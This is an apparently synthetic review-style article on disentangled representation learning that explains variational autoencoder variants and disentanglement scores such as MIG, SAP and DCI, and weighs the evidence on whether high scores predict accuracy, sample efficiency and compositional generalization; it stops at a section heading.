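# Does a high disentanglement score predict compositional generalization and usefulness in later tasks?

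## What a disentanglement score measures

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to turn raw data, most often images, into a short list of numbers, each standing for one property of the data. Yoshua Bengio formulated the idea in 2009. Its supporters expect a model that stores colour and shape separately to recognise new combinations of the two, and to learn new tasks from fewer labelled examples. To compare methods, researchers compute disentanglement scores, which measure how closely the learned numbers match the true properties one to one. Whether a high score is associated with any of the expected benefits depends partly on how the score is computed.

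### Factors, codes and three image sets

*Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses a common teaching example, an image set called 3DShapes. Each image shows one object between coloured walls and a coloured floor, and six settings completely determine the picture. Each setting is a factor of variation, meaning a property that can change while the others stay the same. A neural network called an encoder receives only the image and returns a vector of, say, ten numbers. This vector is the representation, and each number in it is a code. In symbols, a process $g$ turns factor values $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into an image $x$, and the encoder turns $x$ into codes $c_1,\dots,c_L$. In a fully disentangled representation, changing the wall colour changes only one of the ten codes.

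Most of the experiments on the subject use 3DShapes or one of two similar sets.

| Image set | Images | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280 black-and-white drawings of a flat shape | shape, size, orientation, horizontal position, vertical position |
| 3DShapes | 480,000 rendered scenes | object shape, object size, object colour, wall colour, floor colour, viewing angle |
| MPI3D | about 1 million photographs of a robot arm holding an object | object colour (6 values), object shape (6), object size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two rotations of the arm (40 each) |

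The factors in MPI3D can be combined in 1,036,800 ways, and the dataset has one photograph of each combination, so the factors are statistically independent. Such independence is rare outside the laboratory. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fruit. Type and colour are different concepts, but knowing a fruit's type tells you a lot about its colour, so a code for one will carry information about the other whatever the encoder.

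### Autoencoders that press for independent codes

The methods behind most of the scores reported in the literature are variants of the variational autoencoder. An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together: the encoder compresses an image into codes and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. In the variational version the encoder returns a mean and a variance for each code, and the decoder works from a random draw out of that bell curve. Training maximises

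$$\mathbb{E}_{q(c|x)}[\log p(x|c)] - D_{KL}(q(c|x)\,\|\,p(c)).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It penalises the encoder when its output distribution differs from a fixed prior $p(c)$, typically a set of independent standard bell curves. After training, researchers usually take the means as the representation instead of drawing random samples.

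Because the prior treats the codes as independent, the penalty already pushes somewhat towards independence. Beta-VAE pushes harder by multiplying the penalty by a number $\beta$ greater than 1. This has a cost, which becomes visible when one averages the penalty over all images. It then splits into the mutual information between image and codes (how much the codes tell about the image) plus the distance between the prior and $q(c)$, the distribution of codes pooled over the whole data set. Raising $\beta$ therefore also squeezes out information, and the reconstructions get worse. FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE leave the mutual information alone and add a separate penalty on the total correlation,

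$$D_{KL}\Big(q(c)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(c_j)\Big),$$

which is zero exactly when the pooled codes are independent. FactorVAE estimates it with an extra network trained to tell real code vectors from shuffled ones, beta-TCVAE with a sampling formula. DIP-VAE pushes the covariance matrix of the codes towards the identity matrix, so that no two codes correlate; one variant does this for the means and the other for the random draws.

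These methods are trained without factor values, and their codes can be independent of one another without matching the factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that any set of two or more independent factors can be scrambled in infinitely many ways that leave the distribution of the images unchanged, even though every new variable depends on every old one. A method trained only on images therefore cannot distinguish the original factors from the scrambled ones. Which set it finds, if either, depends on the assumptions built into the model and on luck in how they fit the data.

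In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) trained more than 14,000 models on eight data sets, using six methods, with six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Stronger penalties in beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE made the random draws less correlated, as intended, but made the means, which people use in practice, more correlated. The variation in scores helps researchers study usefulness because it gives them thousands of models that share an architecture but differ widely in score.

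### Four properties that go under one name

Modularity means that each code carries information about at most one factor. Compactness means that each factor is stored in one code or very few. A representation can have either property without the other. Suppose an encoder stores the viewing angle as a sine and a cosine. Both codes carry information only about the angle, so the representation is modular, but it is not compact because the angle takes up two codes. Carbonneau and colleagues see this as a reason not to insist on compactness, since a single number for the angle has to jump from $2\pi$ back to 0 at the full turn. An encoder could also give every pair of wall colour and floor colour its own value on one code. This is compact because each factor occupies a single code, but it is not modular because that code carries information about both factors.

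Informativeness is how accurately a later model can predict the factor values from all the codes together, and explicitness is how simple that model can be. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, separate the two with three artificial representations. The first is the true factor values with added noise. A linear model extracts nearly all the available information, but the noise limits how accurate any model can be. The second is the raw pixels, which contain all the factor values, but a linear model predicts them poorly and only a more flexible one recovers them. The third is a set of linear mixtures of the factors, with every factor spread evenly over every code. A linear model recovers all the factors perfectly, so informativeness and explicitness are as high as possible, but modularity is zero. Eastwood and colleagues score explicitness separately by tracking prediction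 error as the readout model grows.

Terminology varies between papers. Some call modularity "disentanglement" and compactness "completeness", and Carbonneau and colleagues use "explicitness" where others use "informativeness". Explicitness and informativeness are hard to tell apart with a linear readout, because the accuracy of a linear model depends on both.

### How the main scores work

The BetaVAE score is based on interventions that hold one factor fixed. In each round, one picks a factor at random, such as wall colour, and generates 64 pairs of images. The two images in each pair share the same wall colour, while everything else varies. One then takes the absolute difference between the two code vectors in each pair and averages these differences over the 64 pairs. If one entry of the code vector encodes only wall colour, its average difference is close to zero. A linear classifier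 is trained on thousands of rounds to predict the fixed factor from the averaged differences. The score is its accuracy on new rounds, and random guessing among $K$ factors gives $1/K$.

The FactorVAE score uses the same idea with a simpler classifier. In each round, the evaluator fixes one factor at a single value, generates 64 images, and divides each code's variance across those images by its variance over the whole data set. The code with the lowest ratio gets one vote for the fixed factor. The evaluator then assigns each code to the factor for which it received the most votes. The score is the share of new rounds in which the factor assigned to the lowest-ratio code matches the fixed factor.

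The other scores need no interventions, only a sample of images with their factor values. The mutual information gap, or MIG, looks at one factor at a time. It finds the two codes that have the highest and second-highest mutual information with the factor, and takes the difference:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(c_{(1)};z_k)-I(c_{(2)};z_k)}{H(z_k)}.$$

Dividing by the entropy $H(z_k)$, the total uncertainty about the factor, puts every factor on the same scale. To estimate the mutual information, Locatello and colleagues divided each code's values into 20 bins. SAP (separated attribute predictability) uses the same kind of gap but measures how well each code predicts the factor on its own. For a continuous factor, this measure is the $R^2$ of a linear regression; for a discrete factor, it is the performance of a classifier.

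DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and it returns three numbers. One first trains a model to predict every factor from all the codes, in the original proposal a sparse linear regression or a random forest. From the trained model one reads off an importance matrix $R$, whose entry $R_{ij}$ says how much code $i$ contributes to predicting factor $j$, scaled so that the contributions to each factor add up to 1. Disentanglement then goes through the matrix code by code. Dividing a code's row by its sum gives shares $P_{i1},\dots,P_{iK}$, and the code scores

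$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{ik}\log_K P_{ik},$$

which is 1 minus the entropy of the shares. A code that matters for one factor only gets 1, and a code that matters equally for all of them gets 0. The overall score $D$ is an average of the $D_i$, weighted by how much each code contributes in total. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, asking how many codes each factor needs, and informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

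Ridgeway and Mozer's Modularity score (capitalized here to distinguish it from the property) also scores each code separately. According to *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019), it takes the code's mutual information with each factor, sums the squares of all but the largest value, divides by $K-1$ times the square of the largest, and subtracts the result from 1. The overall score is an unweighted average, unlike DCI's, so a code that carries almost no information counts as much as one that carries a whole factor.

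BetaVAE, FactorVAE, Modularity and the D of DCI mostly track modularity, while MIG, SAP and the C of DCI track compactness. Putting two factors into one code does not lower an encoder's MIG or SAP score as long as no other code carries either factor.

However, none of the single-number scores measures a single property. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) simulated codes that matched the factors one to one, then blended in more and more noise. The codes stayed modular and compact throughout, but MIG, SAP and the Modularity score fell gradually to 0, and the FactorVAE score collapsed past the halfway mark. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) also warns that some single-number scores may mix modularity with informativeness. Part of any correlation between such a score and success on a later task may therefore reflect how much information the codes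 hold.

All of these scores also require known factor values, and the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores require a way to generate or look up images with a chosen factor held fixed. Locatello and colleagues found the scores stable with 10,000 labelled examples and clearly less stable with 100. This literature therefore relies mainly on artificial image sets, which come with labels.

### Two factors, two codes and a rotation

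A small calculation shows what the scores react to. Take two independent factors $z_1$ and $z_2$ with equal variance and copy them into two codes. Then rotate the pair of codes by an angle $\theta$:

$$c_1 = z_1\cos\theta - z_2\sin\theta,\qquad c_2 = z_1\sin\theta + z_2\cos\theta.$$

A linear model can always undo the rotation, since $z_1 = c_1\cos\theta + c_2\sin\theta$ and $z_2 = c_2\cos\theta - c_1\sin\theta$. If we use the squared weights as importances, both rows of the DCI matrix contain $\cos^2\theta$ and $\sin^2\theta$, and $D$ follows from the entropy formula. For SAP, code $c_1$ alone predicts $z_1$ with an $R^2$ of $\cos^2\theta$ and $c_2$ alone with $\sin^2\theta$, so the gap is $\cos 2\theta$.

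| Rotation | DCI disentanglement, squared weights | DCI disentanglement, absolute weights | SAP | $R^2$ of a linear readout from both codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10° | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 20° | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 45° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A score can thus fall from perfect to zero while the readable information stays the same. How fast it falls depends partly on a choice that the definition of DCI leaves open. At 20 degrees, DCI is 0.48 if one squares the weights and 0.16 if one takes their absolute values.

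The two intervention scores, FactorVAE and BetaVAE, behave differently again. When $z_1$ is fixed and $z_2$ varies, $c_1$ changes in proportion to $\sin\theta$ and $c_2$ in proportion to $\cos\theta$, so $c_1$ varies less than $c_2$ at every angle below 45 degrees. The FactorVAE vote therefore always goes to the right code at those angles, and the score is still perfect at 44 degrees but drops to chance at 45. The same reasoning holds for the BetaVAE score. *Towards an Improved Metric* reports similar insensitivity in simulations with gradually mixed codes, where the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores did not change while MIG and SAP fell to 0 when the codes were only partly mixed.

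The rotation is also a simple example of the theorem about scrambled factors. If the two factors are independent and follow standard normal distributions, the rotated codes do too. An objective that measures only independence therefore has the same value at 0 degrees as at 45.

The angle between the factors and the codes does matter for some later models. A decision tree splits on one code at a time, so it needs many small steps to approximate a boundary that runs diagonally across two codes. Eastwood and colleagues found that a linear model easily decoded their linear mixtures, but shallow random forests did not. The effect of a low disentanglement score on later performance therefore depends on which model uses the codes.

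A representation can also score high on disentanglement while missing information. On MPI3D, Eastwood and colleagues added a little noise to the true factor values and measured a disentanglement of 0.97 and an informativeness of 0.89. Their linear mixtures scored 0.13 on disentanglement and 1.0 on informativeness.

### How far the scores agree

If scores differ on which models are disentangled, a finding that "disentanglement" helps or does not help applies only to the score used. Locatello and colleagues compared the scores by rank correlation, which measures how similarly two scores order the same models. On dSprites and two variants of it, one with coloured shapes and one with patches of a Munch painting as background, all scores except Modularity correlated strongly, though another score, based on interventions, was a partial exception. On the remaining data sets the correlations were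 mild. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores correlated closely with each other, as did MIG and the D of DCI.

Metrics can disagree more on individual models than they do on average. Locatello and colleagues varied one code at a time in two models trained on 3DShapes, and the decoded images looked about equally disentangled. The model with the higher MIG (0.66 versus 0.33) had the lower DCI disentanglement (0.77 versus 0.94).

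The metrics disagree partly because they define disentanglement differently and partly because they measure it differently. MIG, SAP, Modularity and DCI all start with a table that relates codes to factors and reduce it to one number. Locatello and colleagues tried every pairing of table and formula. Given the same table, MIG, SAP and DCI completeness agreed closely, and DCI disentanglement agreed less with them, as their definitions suggest. But changing the table while keeping the formula also changed the ranking of the models. The close match between MIG and DCI disentanglement in the raw comparison is therefore partly due to how each estimates its table. The autoencoders also contribute, because they tend to produce either clean one-to-one codes or thorough mixtures, and in both cases modularity and compactness rise and fall together. The agreement could be lower with another family of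 models.

The choice of predictor alone can greatly change a DCI score. Eastwood and colleagues computed the score for the raw pixels of MPI3D, which are not disentangled. With a neural network as predictor, the pixels scored 0.22 and a beta-VAE scored 0.46. With a random forest, the pixels scored 0.84 and the beta-VAE 0.39.

The disagreement between scores also matters when choosing training settings. Locatello and colleagues took the settings that did best on one score, tried them with a new random seed, and compared them with randomly chosen settings. The selected settings did at least as well in 81.9% of trials when judged by the same score on the same data set, and in 62.1% when judged by a different score.

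### Two flaws that Mahon and colleagues found

Disagreement between scores does not show whether any of them is right. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023) argue in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* that the common scores share two faults.

Most disentanglement scores find the best code for each factor separately, so two factors can be matched to the same code. As a result, a score can fall when an encoder moves closer to one code per factor, which should raise it. Mahon and colleagues give the example of an encoder with two codes for images of blue and yellow squares and circles. The first code is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles and 0 or 1 at random otherwise, so it predicts shape and colour with 75% accuracy each. The second code is noise. If the second code improves until it predicts shape with 70% accuracy, the encoder is closer to one code per factor, but the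 gap between the two codes for shape narrows. MIG for shape therefore falls from 0.19 to 0.07, and SAP, averaged over both factors, falls from 0.25 to 0.15. The average of DCI's disentanglement and completeness also falls.

The case against DCI is weaker than that average suggests. With mutual information as the importance in the formulas above, $D$, the part of DCI meant to track modularity, rises from 0 before the improvement to about 0.23 after it, as it should. Completeness drops from 1 to about 0.52 because shape now occupies two codes, so the example is mainly evidence against scores of compactness. However, Mahon and colleagues show that the shared-code problem arises in trained models. In a beta-TCVAE trained on 3DShapes, object size and object colour both had their highest mutual information with the same code.

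The other fault is that most scores assess codes one at a time and miss information that several codes carry jointly. Suppose a code $c_0$ carries a two-valued factor cleanly, but the same factor also equals the exclusive-or of $c_1$ and $c_2$, meaning it is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Together $c_1$ and $c_2$ determine the factor, but neither carries any information about it alone, so pairwise comparison does not detect the problem. A linear predictor misses it too. Mahon and colleagues leave open what DCI would return with a nonlinear predictor.

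Their two replacement scores address these faults in turn. Single-neuron classification assigns each factor its own code, choosing the assignment that maximises total mutual information, and measures how accurately that code alone predicts the factor, adjusted for chance. In the example of squares and circles, this score rises from 0.25 to 0.45. Neuron knockout trains two small neural networks to predict the factor, one from all the codes and one from all but the assigned code. The score is the drop in accuracy from the first to the second, and a large drop means that only the assigned code held the information.

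On real models, the drops were mostly small. For a beta-VAE on 3DShapes, the assigned code alone scored 19.9% on average over the factors, a linear model on all codes 79.0%, and a neural network on all codes 99.8%. Removing the assigned code lowered the network's score by 8.0 points. Of the six methods tested on 3DShapes, only the two versions of PartedVAE, one of them trained with some labels, had much larger drops, of 60.2 and 41.8 points. Mahon and colleagues conclude that the codes of supposedly disentangled models are still heavily entangled. The knockout result alone would not establish that, since removing one code would also have little effect if a second code held another clean copy of the factor, but the low scores of the single codes also support their conclusion.

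They defend the new scores by citing how well those scores predict accuracy on unseen combinations of shape and size. But single-neuron classification, by construction, still requires each factor to lie along one code. In the rotation example, its score would fall as the angle grew to 45 degrees, even though the linear readout would stay perfect.

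## What it would mean for the score to predict usefulness

A disentanglement score describes how codes relate to factors and involves no later task. Expecting a benefit from a high score therefore takes a further argument, which usually has four premises:

1. A few separable factors generate the data.
2. A high score shows that the encoder has separated those factors.
3. Later tasks depend on only a few of the factors.
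4. A readout model that can use each factor on its own will need fewer labelled examples and will handle new combinations of factor values.

The readout model is trained on the finished representation to do the later task. According to Locatello's *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), the field starts by assuming that a few factors generate real data and that recovering them should help with arbitrary later tasks. Van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) argue in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* that this should help because a factor with its own codes is easy to read and does not shift when something else in the image changes.

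### How each premise could fail

The assumption that factors are separable fails when two properties cannot vary independently, and it holds less well when they rarely do, as with the type and colour of fruit. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) tested the second case with images in which two factors were correlated, such as object size and viewing angle in 3DShapes. The overall scores, which average over all factors and so can hide a failure on one pair, showed no clear trend as the correlation grew stronger. But DCI scores for only the two correlated factors showed that the encoders still entangled them.

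Most scores also seem to be weaker predictors when the factors depend on each other. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) compared scores with the accuracy of a random forest trained on 1,000 examples. Most scores had a moderate to high rank correlation with accuracy when the factors were independent. Sufficiency, which measures how fully a code captures its factor, was the most reliable predictor, especially when the factors were dependent.

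An entangled representation with a high score would refute the second premise, at least for that score. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) concluded that existing scores do not meet two requirements, that they be high for every disentangled representation and low for every entangled one. In *Enriching Disentanglement*, a representation that was not modular by the paper's own definition got a perfect 1.00 on the BetaVAE score, the FactorVAE score, MIG and the D of DCI. The problem was still open in 2026, when *Who Guards the Guardians?* found in simulations that scores change with the correlation between factors even when the degree of mixing stays the same. When one factor was a function of two others, an encoder could drop it without losing information, yet the scores behaved as if an independent factor were missing.

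The third premise is about how many factors each task depends on. Suppose the target $y$ depends on one factor, and that factor has its own code $c_y$, independent of the rest. Then $p(y\mid c)=p(y\mid c_y)$, and the best classifier can ignore every other code. If the target depends on all the factors, the classifier needs all of their codes. Eastwood and colleagues used both kinds of task on MPI3D. Seven tasks were to predict whether a single factor was above its median, and seven were to predict a randomly weighted sum of all seven factors. Across 30 representations, explicitness correlated with average performance at 0.96 for linear readouts and 0.88 for random forests. The correlations for disentanglement were much weaker with linear readouts. The design partly guarantees this result, because a linear model that can predict each factor well from a code can also predict their weighted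 sums well.

The number of possible combinations shows why the fourth premise is appealing. The seven factors of MPI3D have 100 values between them but 1,036,800 combinations. A readout that treats each factor separately has only 100 values to learn, and a small fraction of the combinations is enough to cover them all. In a simple example from Mahon and colleagues, a network that has learned to identify blue squares, blue circles and yellow squares should recognise a yellow circle, because it has already learned "yellow" and "circle".

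However, whether separation reduces the number of training examples needed depends on the readout. For example, ridge regression fits a linear readout with weights $w$ by minimising squared error plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. If $R$ rotates the codes $c$, the weights $Rw$ make the same predictions from the rotated codes, because $(Rw)^\top(Rc)=w^\top c$, and have the same penalty, because $\lVert Rw\rVert=\lVert w\rVert$. Trained on the same examples, this readout therefore makes the same errors whether the codes are separated or rotated by 45 degrees. Separation can reduce the number of examples needed only for a readout that favours using few codes, such as a decision tree or a linear model with a penalty on absolute weights.

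Generalization to new combinations can also fail before the readout is used, if the encoder incorrectly encodes images unlike those it was trained on. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) calls the relationship between disentanglement and compositional generalization unclear, and cites models that reached high disentanglement but failed on new combinations when factors interacted. Factors interact when they jointly determine the same part of the data, as shape and position determine the same pixels.

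### Correlated, sufficient, necessary or causal

"Disentanglement helps" can stand for any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | In a given set of encoders, those with higher scores tend to do better on the later task | Score and performance order the encoders in unrelated or opposite ways |
| Sufficiency | Every encoder with a high score does well | One high-scoring encoder that does badly |
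| Necessity | Only encoders with a high score do well | One low-scoring encoder that does well |
| Cause | Raising disentanglement and changing nothing else improves performance | A change in disentanglement alone that leaves performance where it was |

Suppose the better-trained encoders in some set store more information and also separate the factors better, but the readout benefits only from the extra information. The disentanglement score then correlates with performance even though disentanglement doesn't improve it. Disentanglement can also help without producing a correlation. A stronger beta-VAE penalty may separate the factors better but discard information, and if the gain and the loss cancel, the correlation is zero.

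With noise-free codes and a linear readout, one-to-one codes are sufficient for perfect accuracy but not necessary, since rotated codes do just as well. If the readout can use only one code, some separation is necessary, because a factor needs a code that carries it clearly, but it is not sufficient, because a separate code can be too noisy to use.

A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim of sufficiency or necessity. Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024) challenged necessity this way in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, looking for poorly disentangled encoders that still did well at visual reasoning.

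Causation is harder to establish, because one has to change disentanglement while holding everything else fixed. *FlowComposer* (2026), which studies the recognition of unseen attribute-object pairs, comes close. It compared a model with and without a module that splits image features into an attribute part and an object part, keeping the backbone and training protocol the same. Removing the module clearly lowered performance on every data set. But the split was far from clean, since each part still predicted the other's label well above chance, and on some data sets the module also seemed to remove useful cues. The comparison is good evidence that the module helps, but weaker evidence that separation is the reason, because the module also adds parameters and computation.

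### The standard study

Most of the evidence comes from one experimental design. Researchers choose an image set with known factors and train many encoders on the images alone, varying the method, the penalty strength and the random seed but keeping the architecture fixed. They then use the factor values to score every encoder. Locatello and colleagues trained 1,800 encoders per data set this way in 2019.

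Next they freeze the encoders, so that training on the later task cannot change the codes, and train readouts on the frozen codes. Results also vary with the readouts' settings and seeds, so it helps to train several readouts per encoder and average their results. van Steenkiste and colleagues trained ten for each of 360 encoders. Measuring accuracy after different numbers of labelled examples separates sample efficiency from final accuracy, since an encoder may help when there are few examples but make no difference when there are many.

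The last step is a rank correlation between score and accuracy. With $n$ encoders and no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between encoder $i$'s rank by score and its rank by accuracy. If five encoders rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by score and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by accuracy, the squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho$ is 0.8. Ranks discard the size of the gain. A correlation of 1 is possible even if the best encoder beats the worst by a tenth of a percentage point, so the accuracies themselves also matter.

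### Controls for information

The main rival explanation is that high-scoring encoders simply hold more readable information. Locatello and colleagues raised this possibility for their own correlations, and van Steenkiste and colleagues raised it for DCI and SAP.

One remedy is to compare encoders that are equally informative. Few encoders match exactly, so Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, introduced an adjusted score. For encoder $m$ with score $s_m$,

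$$s_m^{\text{adj}} = s_m-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i\in N(m)} s_i,$$

where $N(m)$ contains the five encoders closest to $m$ in informativeness. An encoder that scores 0.70 while its five neighbours average 0.58 gets an adjusted score of 0.12. It is more disentangled than its informativeness would lead one to expect.

Partial correlation does a similar job with a formula. Write $s$ for the score, $y$ for performance on the later task and $q$ for informativeness. Then

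$$\rho_{sy\cdot q}=\frac{\rho_{sy}-\rho_{sq}\,\rho_{yq}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sq}^2)(1-\rho_{yq}^2)}}.$$

Suppose score and performance correlate at 0.6, and informativeness and performance at 0.8. If score and informativeness correlate at 0.7, the partial correlation between score and performance, controlling for informativeness, is only 0.09, so informativeness accounts for nearly all of the association. If they correlate at 0.3, the partial correlation is 0.63, and the score predicts performance about as well as it did without the control. The raw correlation is 0.6 in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the other two correlations. Nai and colleagues publish all three.

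In the fairness study, Locatello and colleagues adjusted both the score and the outcome for informativeness, whereas Nai and colleagues adjusted only the score. When only the score is adjusted, the outcome keeps all the variation that informativeness causes, which makes the correlation smaller. The factor $1-\rho_{yq}^2$ drops out of the formula's denominator, and the 0.63 in the example shrinks to 0.38. A small correlation after adjusting only the score is therefore weaker evidence against disentanglement than it looks.

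The two studies also measured informativeness differently. The fairness study matched encoders on the accuracy of boosted decision trees, while Nai and colleagues used the accuracy of a linear classifier. Trees work better on separated codes than on rotated ones, so matching on their accuracy can remove part of the benefit of disentanglement. A linear classifier has this problem much less because it can undo a rotation, though it may also do worse when the factors are mixed nonlinearly.

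Using the true factors as codes bypasses the encoder. Van Steenkiste and colleagues did this with some of their reasoning models, which shows how well the readout can do with perfect codes. If the readout still fails, better disentanglement won't fix it. Later work also gives decoders the true factors and tests them on unseen combinations. A second set of codes that mixes the true factors linearly, like the mixtures of Eastwood and colleagues, makes the comparison sharper because both sets contain the same information and differ only in whether the factors are separated.

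The remaining control is to include encoders not designed for disentanglement. Alongside 360 variational autoencoders, Nai and colleagues trained 360 encoders with BYOL, a method that trains an encoder to produce similar representations for two altered copies of an image and does not encourage codes to be independent. In the BYOL group, the correlations between disentanglement scores and reasoning accuracy were mild or negative.

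### How the choice of models and images can mislead

A correlation found with one set of encoders may not hold for others. Locatello and colleagues warned that their fairness results might change with other methods and settings, and the same caution applies to negative findings. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) points out that two earlier studies, which found no correlation or an inverse one between disentanglement and compositional generalization, tested only variational autoencoders that store each code as a single number. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) similarly objects that earlier work covered only unsupervised models and slot-based ones, where each object gets its own vector. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) extended the visual reasoning experiment to weakly supervised encoders and again found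 a benefit only when there were few examples.

The models in a set can also have very similar scores. Nai and colleagues' BYOL encoders hardly differed on the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, and when differences are that small, minor measurement errors determine the ranking. A weak correlation in such a group is little evidence about the effect of a large difference in disentanglement. Selecting models by outcome causes a related problem. Van Steenkiste and colleagues computed correlations separately for the better and worse halves of their models, but they advised care because they had split the models by final accuracy.

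Showing only the best seed is also misleading. Locatello and colleagues argue that one well-disentangled model from a favourable seed proves that such a model exists but gives no way of finding it without labels. The best of several hundred encoders can still disprove a claim that something is necessary, because one counterexample is enough, but it cannot show how a typical encoder performs.

Finally, a score may not hold for images unlike those it was computed on. If a study withholds all yellow circles from training and computes the score on the remaining images, a perfect score shows only that the encoder separates colour from shape on the combinations it has seen. It may still give a yellow circle the codes of a yellow square. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) found that when images differed from the encoder's training data, disentanglement no longer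 correlated with how well a neural-network readout generalized, and suggested that encoders lose their disentanglement on such images. Computing the score on the withheld images as well would show whether the encoder still separates colour from shape on them.

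## Accuracy and sample efficiency in predicting single factors

The simplest later task is to predict the factors themselves. A readout takes the codes of a 3DShapes image and predicts the wall colour, the object shape and so on, one factor at a time. Each prediction depends on a single factor, so if separated codes help on any task, they should help on this one. A high disentanglement score could go with higher accuracy, a need for fewer labels, or both.

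### Accuracy across thousands of encoders

Locatello and colleagues first ran this test on more than 12,000 encoders and seven data sets, then repeated it in 2020 on the larger collection described earlier. They trained a separate readout for each factor on the frozen codes. Some readouts used logistic regression, a linear model that turns weighted sums of the codes into class probabilities. Others used gradient boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They trained the readouts on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labelled images and measured their average accuracy across factors on 10,000 further images.

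On dSprites and its variants, every score except Modularity correlated with accuracy. The same held to some degree on 3DShapes. The correlation was weaker or absent on other data sets, such as Cars3D, which contains about 17,500 rendered images of cars that differ in type (183 values), viewing direction (24) and camera elevation (4).

These correlations are hard to interpret because the outcome, accuracy in predicting the factors from all the codes, is almost the same as informativeness. Controlling for informativeness would therefore remove most of the variation in the outcome. The DCI score overlaps with the outcome even more, because Locatello and colleagues computed its importance matrix from boosted trees that predict the factors. The score and the outcome come from the same kind of model with the same targets.

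They also checked whether accuracy depends on how well a model meets its training goals, such as low total correlation. Across data sets, the rank correlation between accuracy and these label-free measures ranged from mildly negative to mildly positive, so the independence of a model's codes did not reliably predict how accurate a readout would be.

### Efficiency as a ratio of two accuracies

To test the claim about labels, Locatello and colleagues gave each encoder a statistical efficiency,

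$$\text{efficiency}=\frac{\text{accuracy with 100 labels}}{\text{accuracy with 10,000 labels}}.$$

If separated codes let a readout learn from fewer examples, the ratio of accuracy with 100 labels to final accuracy should be close to 1. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with higher ratios. The clearest exception was on 3DShapes, where encoders with a higher MIG or DCI disentanglement score had higher ratios with boosted trees. The same pattern was weaker on Cars3D.

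It makes sense that the exceptions involved trees, because trees can benefit from separating rotated codes. Logistic regression gains nothing from this when it penalises squared weights, by the same argument as for ridge regression, and the software library used for these readouts applies that penalty by default. But trees showed no reliable gain on the other data sets, so the choice of readout explains only part of the negative result.

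The ratio itself is a larger problem. Consider four hypothetical encoders.

| Encoder | Accuracy, 100 labels | Accuracy, 10,000 labels | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Encoder A is nearly useless, yet it has the highest efficiency because its readout gains almost nothing from the extra 9,900 labels. Encoder B's efficiency is 0.20 lower, even though B does better with 100 labels than A does with 10,000. In the extreme case, an encoder discards the whole image, so the readout can only guess, however many labels it has, and the efficiency is about 1. A milder form of this happened in the experiment. Some encoders trained with AnnealedVAE, a method that gradually relaxes a limit on how much information the codes may carry, had high efficiency on the Munch-background version of dSprites.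 Locatello and colleagues explain that these encoders did badly with both 100 and 10,000 labels.

Encoders C and D show how the ratio can hide a benefit. D is ten percentage points more accurate than C with 100 labels, which is useful to someone who has 100 labels, but it is also more accurate with 10,000, and the two gains cancel in the ratio. On dSprites, where high scores went with high accuracy, a benefit of this kind could easily have gone unnoticed. Conversely, if a strong penalty raises the disentanglement score but also discards information, final accuracy falls, which raises the ratio and makes the encoder look efficient.

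The negative finding therefore shows only that accuracy with few labels did not reliably rise by a larger proportion than accuracy with many. High-scoring encoders could still be more accurate when labels are scarce. When Locatello and colleagues sorted encoders into three groups by MIG or by the D of DCI, the higher groups tended to be more accurate with boosted trees and 100 labels. They concluded that disentanglement is associated with better performance on some data sets, but not with better sample efficiency.

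Two other measures would answer the practical question more directly. The first is the number of labels an encoder needs to reach a target accuracy. At a target of 0.70, encoder B needs 100 labels and encoder A never reaches it. The second is accuracy with 100 labels, compared among encoders that are equally accurate with 10,000. Within such a group, the ratio isn't misleading, because its denominator is the same for every encoder.

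Locatello and colleagues caution that their methods did not reliably produce disentangled codes, so encoders trained with labels might give a different result. They also note that predicting single factors makes little use of how the codes are organised. In the first version of their paper, they knew of no earlier work that compellingly showed disentangled codes to be useful. By 2020 they cited results on fairness and reasoning puzzles as compelling evidence that some notions of disentanglement are useful.

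### Discrete codes and the choice of score

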